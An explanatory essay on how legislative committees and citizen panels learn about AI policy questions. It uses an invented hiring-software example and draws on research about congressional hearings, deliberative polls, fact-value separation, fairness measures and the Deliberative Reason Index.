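# How Legislative Committees and Citizen Panels Become Informed About AI

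## How committees and citizen panels take up AI questions

Legislative committees and citizen panels both study public questions and give judgments on other people's behalf, and both now take up questions about artificial intelligence. A committee is a group of elected legislators who study a subject, hear witnesses and shape bills. For a citizen panel, an organiser recruits lay people to reflect the public, briefs them on a question and asks for their judgment. Few legislators or panelists know the technology well, so what they learn depends on who gets to inform them and what those people say.

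Either body might have to decide whether an employer may let software reject job applicants before any person has read their applications. Part of this question is factual. Researchers could measure how often the software turns away people who would have done the job well, whether it turns away more applicants from some groups than from others, and whether human recruiters do any better. The rest calls for value judgments, which are about what matters or which trade-offs are acceptable. These include whether an employer owes every applicant a human reader, and how many wrongful rejections a cheaper hiring process is worth. Colorado's legislators faced a version of this question in 2024, when they passed a law on AI in key decisions about people's lives, including hiring. A local radio report, KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), calls it the country's first comprehensive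 law of this kind.

### In a legislative committee

Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives introduces a bill requiring a person to review every automated rejection. The Speaker refers the bill to a committee, and much then depends on the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party. The chair does not have to hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and members question them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings*, only a few measures, such as the annual budget resolution, require a hearing before the committee acts.

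A hearing starts with a staff memo. According to the checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), the memo should cover the need for the hearing, its scope, possible witnesses, the number of days and the political considerations, including the "message" of the hearing. Staff therefore consider the politics before any expert has spoken. Once the chair approves, staff give at least a week's public notice, telephone the witnesses and send each a formal letter from the chair. They also compile a briefing book for every member. For the hiring bill, it would contain a description of the subject, the text of the bill and any rival bills side by side, the relevant statutes and court decisions, press articles, a chronology, biographies of the witnesses, their testimony or summaries of it, and a set of questions or talking points.

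The chair also decides which witnesses to invite, although members of the majority may recommend names (Ban, Park and You, *How Are Politicians Informed?*). Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day. No rule caps the number of witnesses. The paper catalogues 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. Witnesses at a hearing on the hiring bill might include a company that sells screening software, an employers' association, a civil rights group and a computer scientist.

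At a hearing, House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness, though the committee decides the order of questioners and may allow longer exchanges (Congressional Research Service, *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, 2006). Staff write many of the questions beforehand. A 2011 guide, apparently written for Republican members but found on the website of the House Rules Committee Democrats, advises members to ask staff which questions need asking and "what the expected answers are". It also suggests getting questions from interest groups. A member who follows this advice is mostly putting answers on the record and learns little from hearing them.

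Some hearings feed into bills. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal telling witnesses at the end of a 2023 Senate hearing on AI that he could go through his draft framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI, or by other witnesses. A chairman's thanks to witnesses are weak evidence of learning, but Blumenthal was referring to particular proposals. A committee can also hold a hearing to explore a subject without a bill. Ban and colleagues argue that the committee then has more freedom to look for analysis, because the chair has not yet taken a public position.

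After the hearing, staff may summarise the testimony and send the witnesses further questions. The committee then meets to amend the bill, a session that Congress calls a markup, and votes on whether to send it to the full House. Amendments can change a bill a good deal, and the accompanying documents are not always updated. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the text behind that state's AI law, went through the Senate's Judiciary Committee and the House's committee on State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs. A late version includes the amendments from both chambers, but the summary on its front page still describes the bill as its sponsors introduced it.

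Most of the staff discussed here work for the chair or for the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. A support agency, such as the Congressional Research Service, is a nonpartisan research body that works for the whole legislature. It supplies reports and analysis but has no say over the witness list or the vote. Congress had a support agency for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995, when a new Republican majority in the House led the move to abolish it.

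Under the five-minute rule, a House committee member can question four witnesses for at most twenty minutes in total, and there is no minimum time a member must spend on the issue. A committee usually needs only two members in the room to take testimony, so a member can miss the hearing, leave the briefing book unopened and still vote on the hiring bill. The same rules apply to a member who has worked on employment law for twenty years.

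### In a deliberative poll

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a citizen panel before and after its members read about an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, originated the method in 1988. His lab, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, claims that the changes in opinion show what the public would conclude if people had the chance to become more informed. According to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

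One of them comes close to the hiring question. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked panelists about the proposals in Colorado's law, including the use of decision-making algorithms at work, in housing and in health care. The lab's report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In October 2023 Stanford ran a poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users, with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. That poll is a better guide to the stages because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers for each one.

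Meta chose to recruit in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling firm YouGov drew people from its own panels, which anyone may join, and gave them the first survey. In the United States it interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 said they were interested in a weekend of discussion. The organisers invited 968 of those and set aside the other 389 as a control group, who would answer both surveys without joining the discussion. Of those invited, 393 took part, and 238 people in the control group completed the second survey.

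The control group only partly shows whether opinions would have changed without the event. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisers of these polls divide volunteers at random. In this poll, however, only about four in ten of the invited Americans turned up, and people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing to change their minds. YouGov weighted the results for age, gender, education and, in the United States, race, but these weights cannot correct for differences in curiosity. Chang and colleagues also compared the two groups' opinions before the event, which is a more direct check.

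Panelists then received briefing materials to prepare for their discussions. The materials gave background and arguments for and against each of 38 policy proposals, and were also available in a video version. An advisory committee vetted them. Panelists then met by video in small groups. Groups on Stanford's online platform usually have between 5 and 12 people, and software moderates them. It manages the queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is abusive. The group can vote to move on to the next proposal. Trained human moderators do this work in the older, face-to-face version of the method.

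Near the end of each session, the group writes and ranks questions for the experts, who answer them in a plenary session with all the groups present. Panelists can question experts much as legislators question witnesses, but they do so jointly and have no say in who the experts are. In 2023, many of the experts came through the advisory committee that had vetted the briefing. There was a similar overlap in the lab's November 2025 poll on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, lists the outside groups and academics who vetted the materials and notes that some of them also served as expert panelists. This overlap saves effort and probably keeps standards up. But a mistake the vetters share can reach panelists twice, in the briefing and in the experts' answers, and nobody in the room has the job of contradicting it, whereas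 at a hearing the minority's witnesses do.

Last, the panelists answer the survey again, rating each proposal from 0 to 10 or choosing "no opinion", and the lab's researchers write the report. Panelists never vote on a common text and cannot rewrite a proposal. A legislator can move an amendment if the hiring bill seems to require the wrong thing, but a panelist who objects to it can raise the problem in discussion and give the proposal a low score, which the researchers count with all the others.

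Even over a weekend, panelists have little time for each proposal. If those in the 2023 poll had talked for eight hours on both days, with no breaks or plenary sessions, they would have had about 25 minutes for each of the 38 proposals, or roughly three 45-second turns per person in a group of ten. But the organisers invited only people who had attended to take the second survey as participants, so everyone whose final opinion counted had spent at least some time on the subject, which is not guaranteed when a committee votes.

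### Assemblies and juries

A citizens' assembly is a large panel that meets over many weekends, hears experts and affected groups, and votes on detailed recommendations. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases with fewer people in a few days. A deliberative poll, one of the shorter formats, takes a bigger sample and records what each person thinks, without producing a joint recommendation. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* gives averages for each format from cases that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had collected by 2020.

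| Type of panel | People per panel | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Consecutive days | Individual opinions and how they changed |

The figures for assemblies rest on six cases. Organisers also use the names loosely, and Česnulaitytė classifies five self-described assemblies as juries. Her data cover only panels that a public authority commissioned and that met face to face for at least a day, so they exclude the online polls on AI that Stanford has run with companies.

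The extra time gives the panelists more control. Assembly members can often ask for more information or another expert, and the gaps between meetings let the organiser find one. An independent group of researchers often prepares the evidence, and trained facilitators lead the discussion. A deliberative poll follows a fixed process that participants cannot change.

The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 government uses of citizen panels in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 people. Of the 148 most recent, 41% dealt with the environment. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a more ambitious panel for AI questions. A citizens' assembly, independent of governments and the leading AI companies, would decide how fast the most advanced systems should develop.

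### Why AI developers have a stake in both

The hiring question also arises for developers of AI systems. Before a recruiter asks a system to sort applications, its developers must have decided what it should refuse to do, and they need a source for the values behind that decision. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose legal alignment, which means using existing law and its processes to specify how AI systems should behave, chiefly because law has public legitimacy. Other researchers would rather ask the public in exercises designed for the purpose. One was the 2025 poll on AI agents, which involved 503 people in India and the United States and six companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents it as a way for companies to learn what people expect of the technology. In both approaches, developers adopt judgments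 that other people made earlier and assume that those people understood what they were judging. If legislators or panelists misunderstood what screening software does, developers inherit the mistake along with the values. Developers therefore need informed value judgments, meaning ones that rest on correct beliefs about the relevant facts, fit the reasons their holders give, and would not change with further accurate information.

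Anyone helping a committee or panel reach such a judgment faces the same tasks in roughly the same order. The first is to separate what evidence can settle about the hiring software from what the members or panelists must decide for themselves. The next tasks are choosing and questioning experts and dealing with the written brief, which an AI system may now have summarised. After that, it is worth checking what people learned and whether they would have judged differently if the same facts had been worded differently, which is called a framing effect. Legislators and citizen panels both considered abortion in Ireland and AI law in Colorado, so the two sets of results can be compared in those cases before anyone decides how much weight each deserves.

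## Separating the technical facts from the value judgment

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer for a type of job, and 300 of them could do it well. Software scores each applicant, and everyone above a threshold gets an interview. The employer can set a strict threshold, set a loose one, or drop the software and interview everyone. These invented figures show what each choice would do.

| Option | Qualified people interviewed | Unqualified people interviewed | Qualified people missed |
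| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict threshold | 180 | 35 | 120 |
| Loose threshold | 255 | 140 | 45 |
| No software | 300 | 700 | 0 |

Loosening the threshold gains 75 qualified people and adds 105 wasted interviews, or 1.4 for each qualified person gained. Researchers can estimate these numbers by interviewing a sample of the people the software rejected. They can't tell from the numbers alone whether the trade is worth making, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a qualified person. Someone who thinks missing one is as bad as *w* wasted interviews should prefer the loose threshold whenever *w* is above 1.4. Dropping the software would gain another 45 qualified people but add 560 more wasted interviews, so it makes sense only if *w* is above about 12.4.

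A panelist whose *w* is 3 would accept up to 225 wasted interviews to find those 75 people. Suppose she believes that loosening the threshold would waste 400, or 5.3 for each person gained, so she votes for the strict threshold. She has chosen wrongly by her own values, and one can say so without criticising those values. Another panelist with the same *w* believes that loosening would waste 150 interviews. He is also mistaken, but he votes for the loose threshold, as he would if he knew the right figure.

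So a factual error matters when it puts someone on the wrong side of their own break-even point. This is useful to know when time is short, as in a weekend poll. Most people choosing between the two thresholds need a rough idea of the 1.4 figure, but not of how the software calculates a score. The exceptions are people whose choice depends on the method, such as someone who objects to any software that judges applicants by their voices.

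Some value judgments don't involve a ratio. A panelist may think that an employer owes every applicant a human reader, however many interviews that wastes. The 1.4 is irrelevant to her, but she still needs other facts, such as whether the recruiters would really read the applications or just approve the software's ranking.

### What makes the judgment informed

People rarely separate facts from values when they talk. "The software is unfair" could be a claim about its error rates, about what applicants deserve, or both. To find out which, one can ask whether the disagreement would remain if both sides accepted the same figures. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite psychological research showing that people conflate moral and factual claims and think a claim more probable when it suits their ideology. A panelist who dislikes automated hiring may therefore overestimate its mistakes.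 Kazeev and Phan discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, but consider this only a partial remedy because existing beliefs can influence the answer. Still, the question takes almost no effort to ask. If the panelist who believes in the 400 wasted interviews says she would switch at 105, her objection was factual. If she would still vote for the strict threshold, she has some other reason, or her *w* is lower than she said.

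That panelist fails the most obvious condition for an informed value judgment, which is having correct beliefs about the relevant facts. A judgment must also fit the reasons its holder gives. A panelist fails this second condition if she knows the figure is 1.4, says that missing a qualified person is as bad as three wasted interviews, and then votes for the strict threshold. She may have an unstated reason, such as the recruiters' workload, so it is worth asking her before calling her inconsistent.

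The remaining condition is that further accurate information would not change the judgment. A panelist might have the right figures and vote for the loose threshold, as his *w* of 3 implies, without knowing that the employer won't hire more recruiters and will halve the length of every interview to fit in the extra 180. If learning this would change his mind, his judgment was not yet informed. This condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can list all the accurate information. In practice, an organiser can ask well-informed people on each side what they would most want the panel to hear.

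A judgment can meet all these conditions and still be bad. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers designing AI to do what a person would want if they were rational and informed. He objects, following the philosopher David Hume, that full information is compatible with any aim, including harming oneself or others. An employer who cares nothing about the people he rejects can know every figure in the table and choose consistently. Anyone using an informed judgment to set rules for AI therefore needs separate limits, such as legal rights, on what the judgment may permit.

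### Value choices inside the evidence

So far the 75 and the 105 have been treated as facts that experts simply hand over.

But somebody had to decide that the evidence for the technical facts was strong enough to report. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that such decisions always involve values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment. Rudner would demand far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

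Suppose the researchers' best estimate is 105 wasted interviews, or about 1.4 for each qualified person, but their data are consistent with anything from 60 to 250. At 250, there are 3.3 wasted interviews for each qualified person, and the panelist whose *w* is 3 should vote the other way. A researcher who tells her only "about 1.4" has decided for her that the chance of misleading her is small enough to accept.

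Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. That would mean giving a panel the whole range from 60 to 250. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that the probability is correct.

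In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas added a more practical difficulty. Researchers make choices with consequences well before they reach a conclusion, for example when they classify their data. Her main case was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Over the years, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes harm to people less likely but needless regulation more likely.

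Borderline applicants raise the same problem. Suppose 25 of the 105 extra wasted interviews are with borderline applicants whom the researchers classified as unqualified. If the researchers classify them as qualified instead, loosening the threshold gains 100 qualified people for 80 wasted interviews, and the break-even point falls from 1.4 to 0.8, even though the applicants and the software are the same.

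Most of the distinction between fact and value survives this argument. Douglas thinks values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but must never replace evidence. The employer's wish for a lower number is no reason to believe the number is lower. The argument does count against giving a panel a single figure without mentioning the choices behind it. An expert who gives the range, and the result under both ways of classifying borderline applicants, leaves most of the value choice to the panel, though some of it stays with the expert because nobody can explain every small decision in a study.

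### Who chooses the measure of fairness

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012). Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while experts, politicians and officials work out the means. Citizens can then be in charge without mastering economics or computer science. In the hiring example, citizens would decide that missing a qualified person is as bad as three wasted interviews, and experts would find the threshold that follows from that decision. A citizen panel is well suited to the citizens' role. A committee does both jobs, because its members debate the aims and write the rule.

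Citizens need some way to know whether experts are pursuing the aims the citizens chose. Christiano relies on people whose knowledge overlaps. A legislator's aide may understand enough computer science to question a specialist, and a journalist may understand enough to question the aide. People also often can't settle their aims until they see what achieving them would involve. A panelist might begin by insisting that the employer miss no qualified applicant, then drop this demand after learning that it would take 560 more wasted interviews than the loose threshold. Citizens and experts therefore have to go back and forth, which is easier in an assembly that meets over several months than in a weekend poll.

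Technical facts and value judgments are harder to separate when the question is fairness. Suppose citizens ask for software that treats two groups of applicants fairly and leave the rest to the experts. Each group has 500 applicants, but more people in group A have the right training. The employer uses the loose threshold for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 100 |
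| Qualified people interviewed | 170 | 85 |
| Unqualified people interviewed | 60 | 80 |
| Share of qualified people interviewed | 85% | 85% |
| Share of all applicants interviewed | 46% | 33% |
| Share of interviewees who are qualified | 74% | 52% |

A qualified applicant has the same 85% chance of an interview in both groups, so by that measure the software is fair. But group B applicants get interviews at only 72% of group A's rate, below the 80% that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The software is also less reliable for group B, since almost half of the interviewees from that group are unqualified.

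Better engineering may reduce these gaps, but it cannot generally remove them all. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of those qualified people who get an interview, and *v* the share of interviewees who are qualified. The share of unqualified people who get an interview is then:

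*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share must also differ, unless the software never passes an unqualified person. So when a larger proportion of applicants in one group is qualified, imperfect software cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also make both kinds of error at equal rates.

Choosing a measure can look like a technical choice of means, even though it decides whether the complaint of the qualified applicant, of group B as a whole, or of the employer counts. Christiano's division still works if citizens choose the measure too, after experts have shown them what each one would do. Experts still have a large part, because few panelists would discover on their own that they can't satisfy every measure at once. But staff or organisers have to separate aims from means again for each question, and they can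 easily treat a value choice as technical without noticing. Legislators can do the same by forbidding discrimination without naming a measure, as Colorado's did in their 2024 law on automated decisions, leaving developers, regulators and courts to choose one.

The employer must also decide what "qualified" means. It might count people whose managers rate them highly, or people who stay for two years, and the software could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kazeev and Phan make the same point about education, where one could grade advice by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They want AI systems to meet fixed standards of accuracy and honesty whatever the public prefers, but they too regard the choice between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values.

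The timing of the question also matters. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem of aligning AI first and add whatever values people want later. For instance, systems that learn by maximising a reward may suit moral theories about maximising good outcomes better than theories about rights. Screening software has a similar bias because it ranks people by a score, which suits someone who thinks in ratios but leaves no room for a right to a human reader. A panel that meets after the employer has bought the software may only get to discuss where to set the threshold.

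### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have tried to estimate from ordinary surveys whether people's opinions would change if they had more information. Larry Bartels did so for US presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens later studied opinions on policy. Simulating informed preferences in this way requires a survey that records people's opinions, their demographic characteristics and how much they know, usually measured by a short quiz or the interviewer's rating.

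The researcher first fits a model of who supports a policy:

chance of support = *f*(*a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*)

Here *K* is a person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, and *D* stands for characteristics such as age, education and income. The function *f* keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last term allows knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently, so that it might make older people more favourable and younger people less. The researcher then sets *K* to 1 for everybody, leaves *D* alone, and averages the predictions:

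simulated support = average of *f*(*a* + *b* + *cD* + *dD*)

The estimated effect of people's lack of knowledge is the difference between the observed support and the support expected if voters were fully informed. Bartels found that incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

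Suppose 40% of the public know little about screening software, and 70% of them support a rule requiring human review. The other 60% know a lot, and 50% of them support the rule. Observed support is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50%, or 58%. If the two groups are demographically the same, the model predicts that the less knowledgeable people would answer like the others if they knew as much, so simulated support is 50%.

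That prediction assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, knowledge is the only relevant difference between those who know a lot and those who know a little. That assumption could easily be false. People who know a lot about screening software may work with it, and may like it for that reason. If teaching the others would lower their support only from 70% to 65%, informed support would be 56%, and the simulation would have exaggerated the effect of ignorance fourfold. Adding more characteristics to the model helps only if the researcher has identified and measured the right ones.

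The choice of quiz also matters, because someone can know which party controls the Senate and still believe that loosening the threshold wastes 400 interviews. Gilens addressed both problems in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) by giving specific facts to randomly chosen people. Those who learned that crime had been falling were less likely to want more spending on prisons. Random selection makes it hard to attribute this result to differences in background or interest. But such an experiment tests the effect of only one or two facts, while a simulation tries to estimate the effect of knowing everything relevant.

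A deliberative poll takes a more direct approach by informing people and asking them again. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, uses this process as a standard for judging whether AI systems influence opinions in a good way. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading language models. The standard is only as good as the polls, which depend on who takes part and whether they learn the facts that matter to their choice.

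### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues developed another measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, in *How Deliberation Happens* (2023). It tests whether people who agree on reasons also agree, to the same degree, on what to do. Participants answer a survey privately before and after deliberating. They place about 20 to 40 statements on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten.

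Researchers then compare every possible pair of participants. They calculate one correlation for the pair's answers to the statements, *r*, and another for their rankings of the options, *q*. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means that their orders are exactly opposite. If *r* and *q* are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent. On a graph of *r* against *q*, such pairs lie on the diagonal, and Niemeyer and colleagues use the distance from that line to measure inconsistency. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index for the whole group as:

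DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*r* − *q*| over all pairs)

A perfectly consistent group scores 1. An average gap of 0.5 gives 0, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that random answers also produce scores near 0. Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but a single gap can be as large as 2, so the formula allows scores below −1. In most real cases the index falls between 0 and 1.

Take three panelists discussing the hiring software.

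| Pair | Agreement on reasons (*r*) | Agreement on options (*q*) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 0.23, so the index is about 0.53. Ana and Carla disagree about nearly everything, but this doesn't lower the index, because their different reasons lead to different choices. Ben and Carla lower it because they lean towards similar options despite their different reasons. If discussion narrowed their gap to 0.1 and left the other gaps unchanged, the index would rise to 0.8 without the three having to agree.

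The most dramatic change that Niemeyer and colleagues describe came in an Australian citizens' jury of 12 people on the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest. The jurors started out agreeing about many of the considerations but not about whether to pave the road, close it or leave it as a rough track. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by both environmental and development interests for this mismatch. During the jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

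The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums Niemeyer and colleagues studied, by about 0.11 on average in their statistical model. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only answered the surveys did not. This is decent evidence that deliberation makes a difference, although Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the index somewhat and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. More days of meetings did not help. The largest benefit came from group building at the start, such as having participants write their own rules for the discussion. Group building mattered most on complex issues, which would include most questions about AI.

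A panel can score high even if its members hold false beliefs. If all the panelists think that loosening the threshold wastes 400 interviews, give the same reasons and rank the options the same way, they score a perfect 1 even if that number is wrong. The surveys also mix facts and values. The rainforest survey included a claim that scientists could investigate, that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, along with one they could not settle, that nobody should permit development in World Heritage areas. Someone using the index on an AI question would have to check the factual statements separately.

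The score also depends on which statements the researchers choose. They usually collect them from long interviews and media coverage. In *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, Flechtner (2025) warns that the lack of a standard method makes results harder to compare. He used a language model to draft statements from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs. That saves work, but an argument missing from the news could then be missing from the survey. The manual for the index's software, Kreia Umbelino and Veri's *deliberr* (2026), describes an original formula and an adjusted one, which is the default, so anyone comparing two scores should check that both use the same formula. The software can also shuffle the data thousands of times to test whether a group's score could be due to chance.

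A group can score well on the index because its members thought alike from the start. This is a particular worry when researchers use AI systems to simulate a panel. Flechtner's 2026 paper covers 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, but their index scores rose only slightly, mostly on the less ethically contested topics. They also began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Flechtner therefore measures diversity separately, by how far apart the participants' survey answers are.

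Applying the index to a legislative committee would be difficult. None of the 19 forums was a committee; 17 consisted of ordinary citizens and two of people with a stake in the issue. The method relies on private answers, which give participants little reason to conform, whereas legislators take public positions and have parties to consider. Without a private survey, the best available evidence is whether the reasons members give at a hearing match the amendments they propose and the votes they cast.

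## Choosing and questioning the experts

The panelist who believes that loosening the threshold would waste 400 interviews needs an expert to tell her the figure is 105. The panel's organiser chooses that expert, as a committee's chair chooses most of the witnesses at a hearing. What members learn depends partly on why the organiser or chair picks one expert over another, and on whether anyone gets to ask the right questions.

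### Who testifies to Congress

Ban and colleagues identified an organisation or role for 97% of the witnesses in their catalogue of hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted these witnesses into 18 types, and the ten largest are listed below.

| Type of witness | Share of witnesses |
| --- | --- |
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8% |
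| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Citizens speaking for themselves | 2.8% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |

Federal officials appear about three times as often as researchers. People who testify only about their own experience, such as being turned down by hiring software, make up less than 3% of witnesses. Researchers' share has grown gradually since 1960, but by the late 2010s committees were hearing about a fifth as many witnesses overall as at the peak in the 1970s.

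A witness's employer is only a rough guide to what the witness will say. Ban and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much testimony was analytical, meaning that it made claims about a policy that evidence could prove false. "The software passes 85% of qualified applicants" is analytical in this sense, but "a machine turned me down and I felt humiliated" is not. They listed 134 word stems and symbols that tend to go with analytical claims, including "data", "cost", "estim" and the percent sign. They then calculated what proportion of each witness's words in transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 came from the list.

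Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest, even after Ban and colleagues adjusted for the committee, the issue and other features of the hearing. The gap between federal officials and private citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words.

That is a small difference, and the measure is crude. One of the highest-scoring statements came from a witness who asked, "when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs", and then broke off. As a check, two student assistants read pairs of paragraphs and chose the more analytical one in each. Their choices had a respectable correlation of 0.6 with the word counts. But a witness who wrongly tells a committee that loosening the threshold wastes 400 interviews scores as well as one who gives the correct figure. A low score also doesn't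 make a citizen's testimony useless. Someone the software wrongly rejected may know nothing about error rates and still help members decide how bad it is to miss a qualified person.

### When chairs look for analysis

Chairs invite different people once there is a bill. Ban and colleagues compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings that explored a subject, using nearly 31,000 House hearings on legislative matters and again adjusting for the committee and the issue.

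| | Average hearing | Difference if there is a bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of witnesses | 9.8 | +2.1 |
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 points |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 points |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 points |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 points |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 points |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 points |
| Labour unions | 2.2% | +0.6 points |

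(These averages give every hearing equal weight, however few witnesses it had. That helps explain why officials reach 35% here but make up only 25% of all witnesses.)

The two groups whose testimony is most analytical both make up a smaller share of the witnesses at hearings on bills. Ban and colleagues think that by this stage members mainly want to know who supports the bill and how much passing it would hurt them politically, so they turn to groups that speak for many people. The drop in corporate witnesses fits this explanation less well. The largest rise is in witnesses from Congress itself, perhaps because members come to speak for their own bills.

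Hearings on bills also have about two more witnesses, so the number of researchers may hardly change, but they have more people to compete with. Someone with good evidence about screening software would probably do best to offer it before anyone writes the hiring bill.

Party control also affects the witness list. When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower than when it did. Researchers' share was 2.2 points higher, and the share from Congress itself was 1.0 point higher. The drop in officials' share was about 2.9 points on issues the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses and about 1.3 points on other issues, though the smaller drop could plausibly be chance.

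Replacing officials with university researchers can lose information, even though both score well for analysis, because officials who run a programme often know things about it that nobody outside does. Those who do testify under divided government also seem to hold back. In *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You found that officials then give less analytical testimony, both at hearings on legislation and at hearings that scrutinise the agencies. Other witnesses showed no such change. For this study they replaced the word list with a model trained on people's judgments of real testimony, which should be more accurate. They had expected political appointees to share less than career officials, but found no significant difference.

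### Why members invite advocates

Records of hearings can't show why a chair preferred one witness to another, or which hearings chairs decided not to hold. In *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, Park avoided this problem by having 135 students play the parts.

A computer hid a prize in one of two boxes. One student played the chair of a two-member committee, and another played the minority member. The chair could hold a hearing, which took 20 points from each of them. At the hearing, the chair called two witnesses and the minority member called one. They could choose advocates, who always named the same box wherever the prize was, or neutral witnesses, who named the right box 80% of the time. A third student, who knew which witnesses were neutral, heard them all and opened a box. Each player earned up to 100 points if that student found the prize.

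With no neutral witness, the third student has a 50% chance of finding the prize. One neutral witness raises this to 80%. A second adds nothing on average, because if the two disagree the student is back to guessing. If there are three, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of the time. The students played 40 rounds under one of five sets of rules.

| Rules | Chairs who held a hearing | Neutral witnesses, out of 3 |
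| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for calling advocates | 94% | 2.99 |
| 20 points per advocate | 97% | 1.15 |
| 20 points per advocate; members want opposite boxes | 98% | 0.40 |
| 10 points per advocate; members want opposite boxes | 73% | 0.70 |
| The same, but the third student also wants the chair's box | 25% | 0.17 |

When members earned nothing for calling advocates, they called neutral witnesses almost every time. When they earned 20 points for calling an advocate, they called only about one neutral witness, as a player trying to maximize points would. The first neutral witness raises the chance of winning 100 points by 30 percentage points, so calling one is worth 30 points, compared with 20 for an advocate. Two more neutral witnesses add less than 10 points in total, so calling advocates instead earns more.

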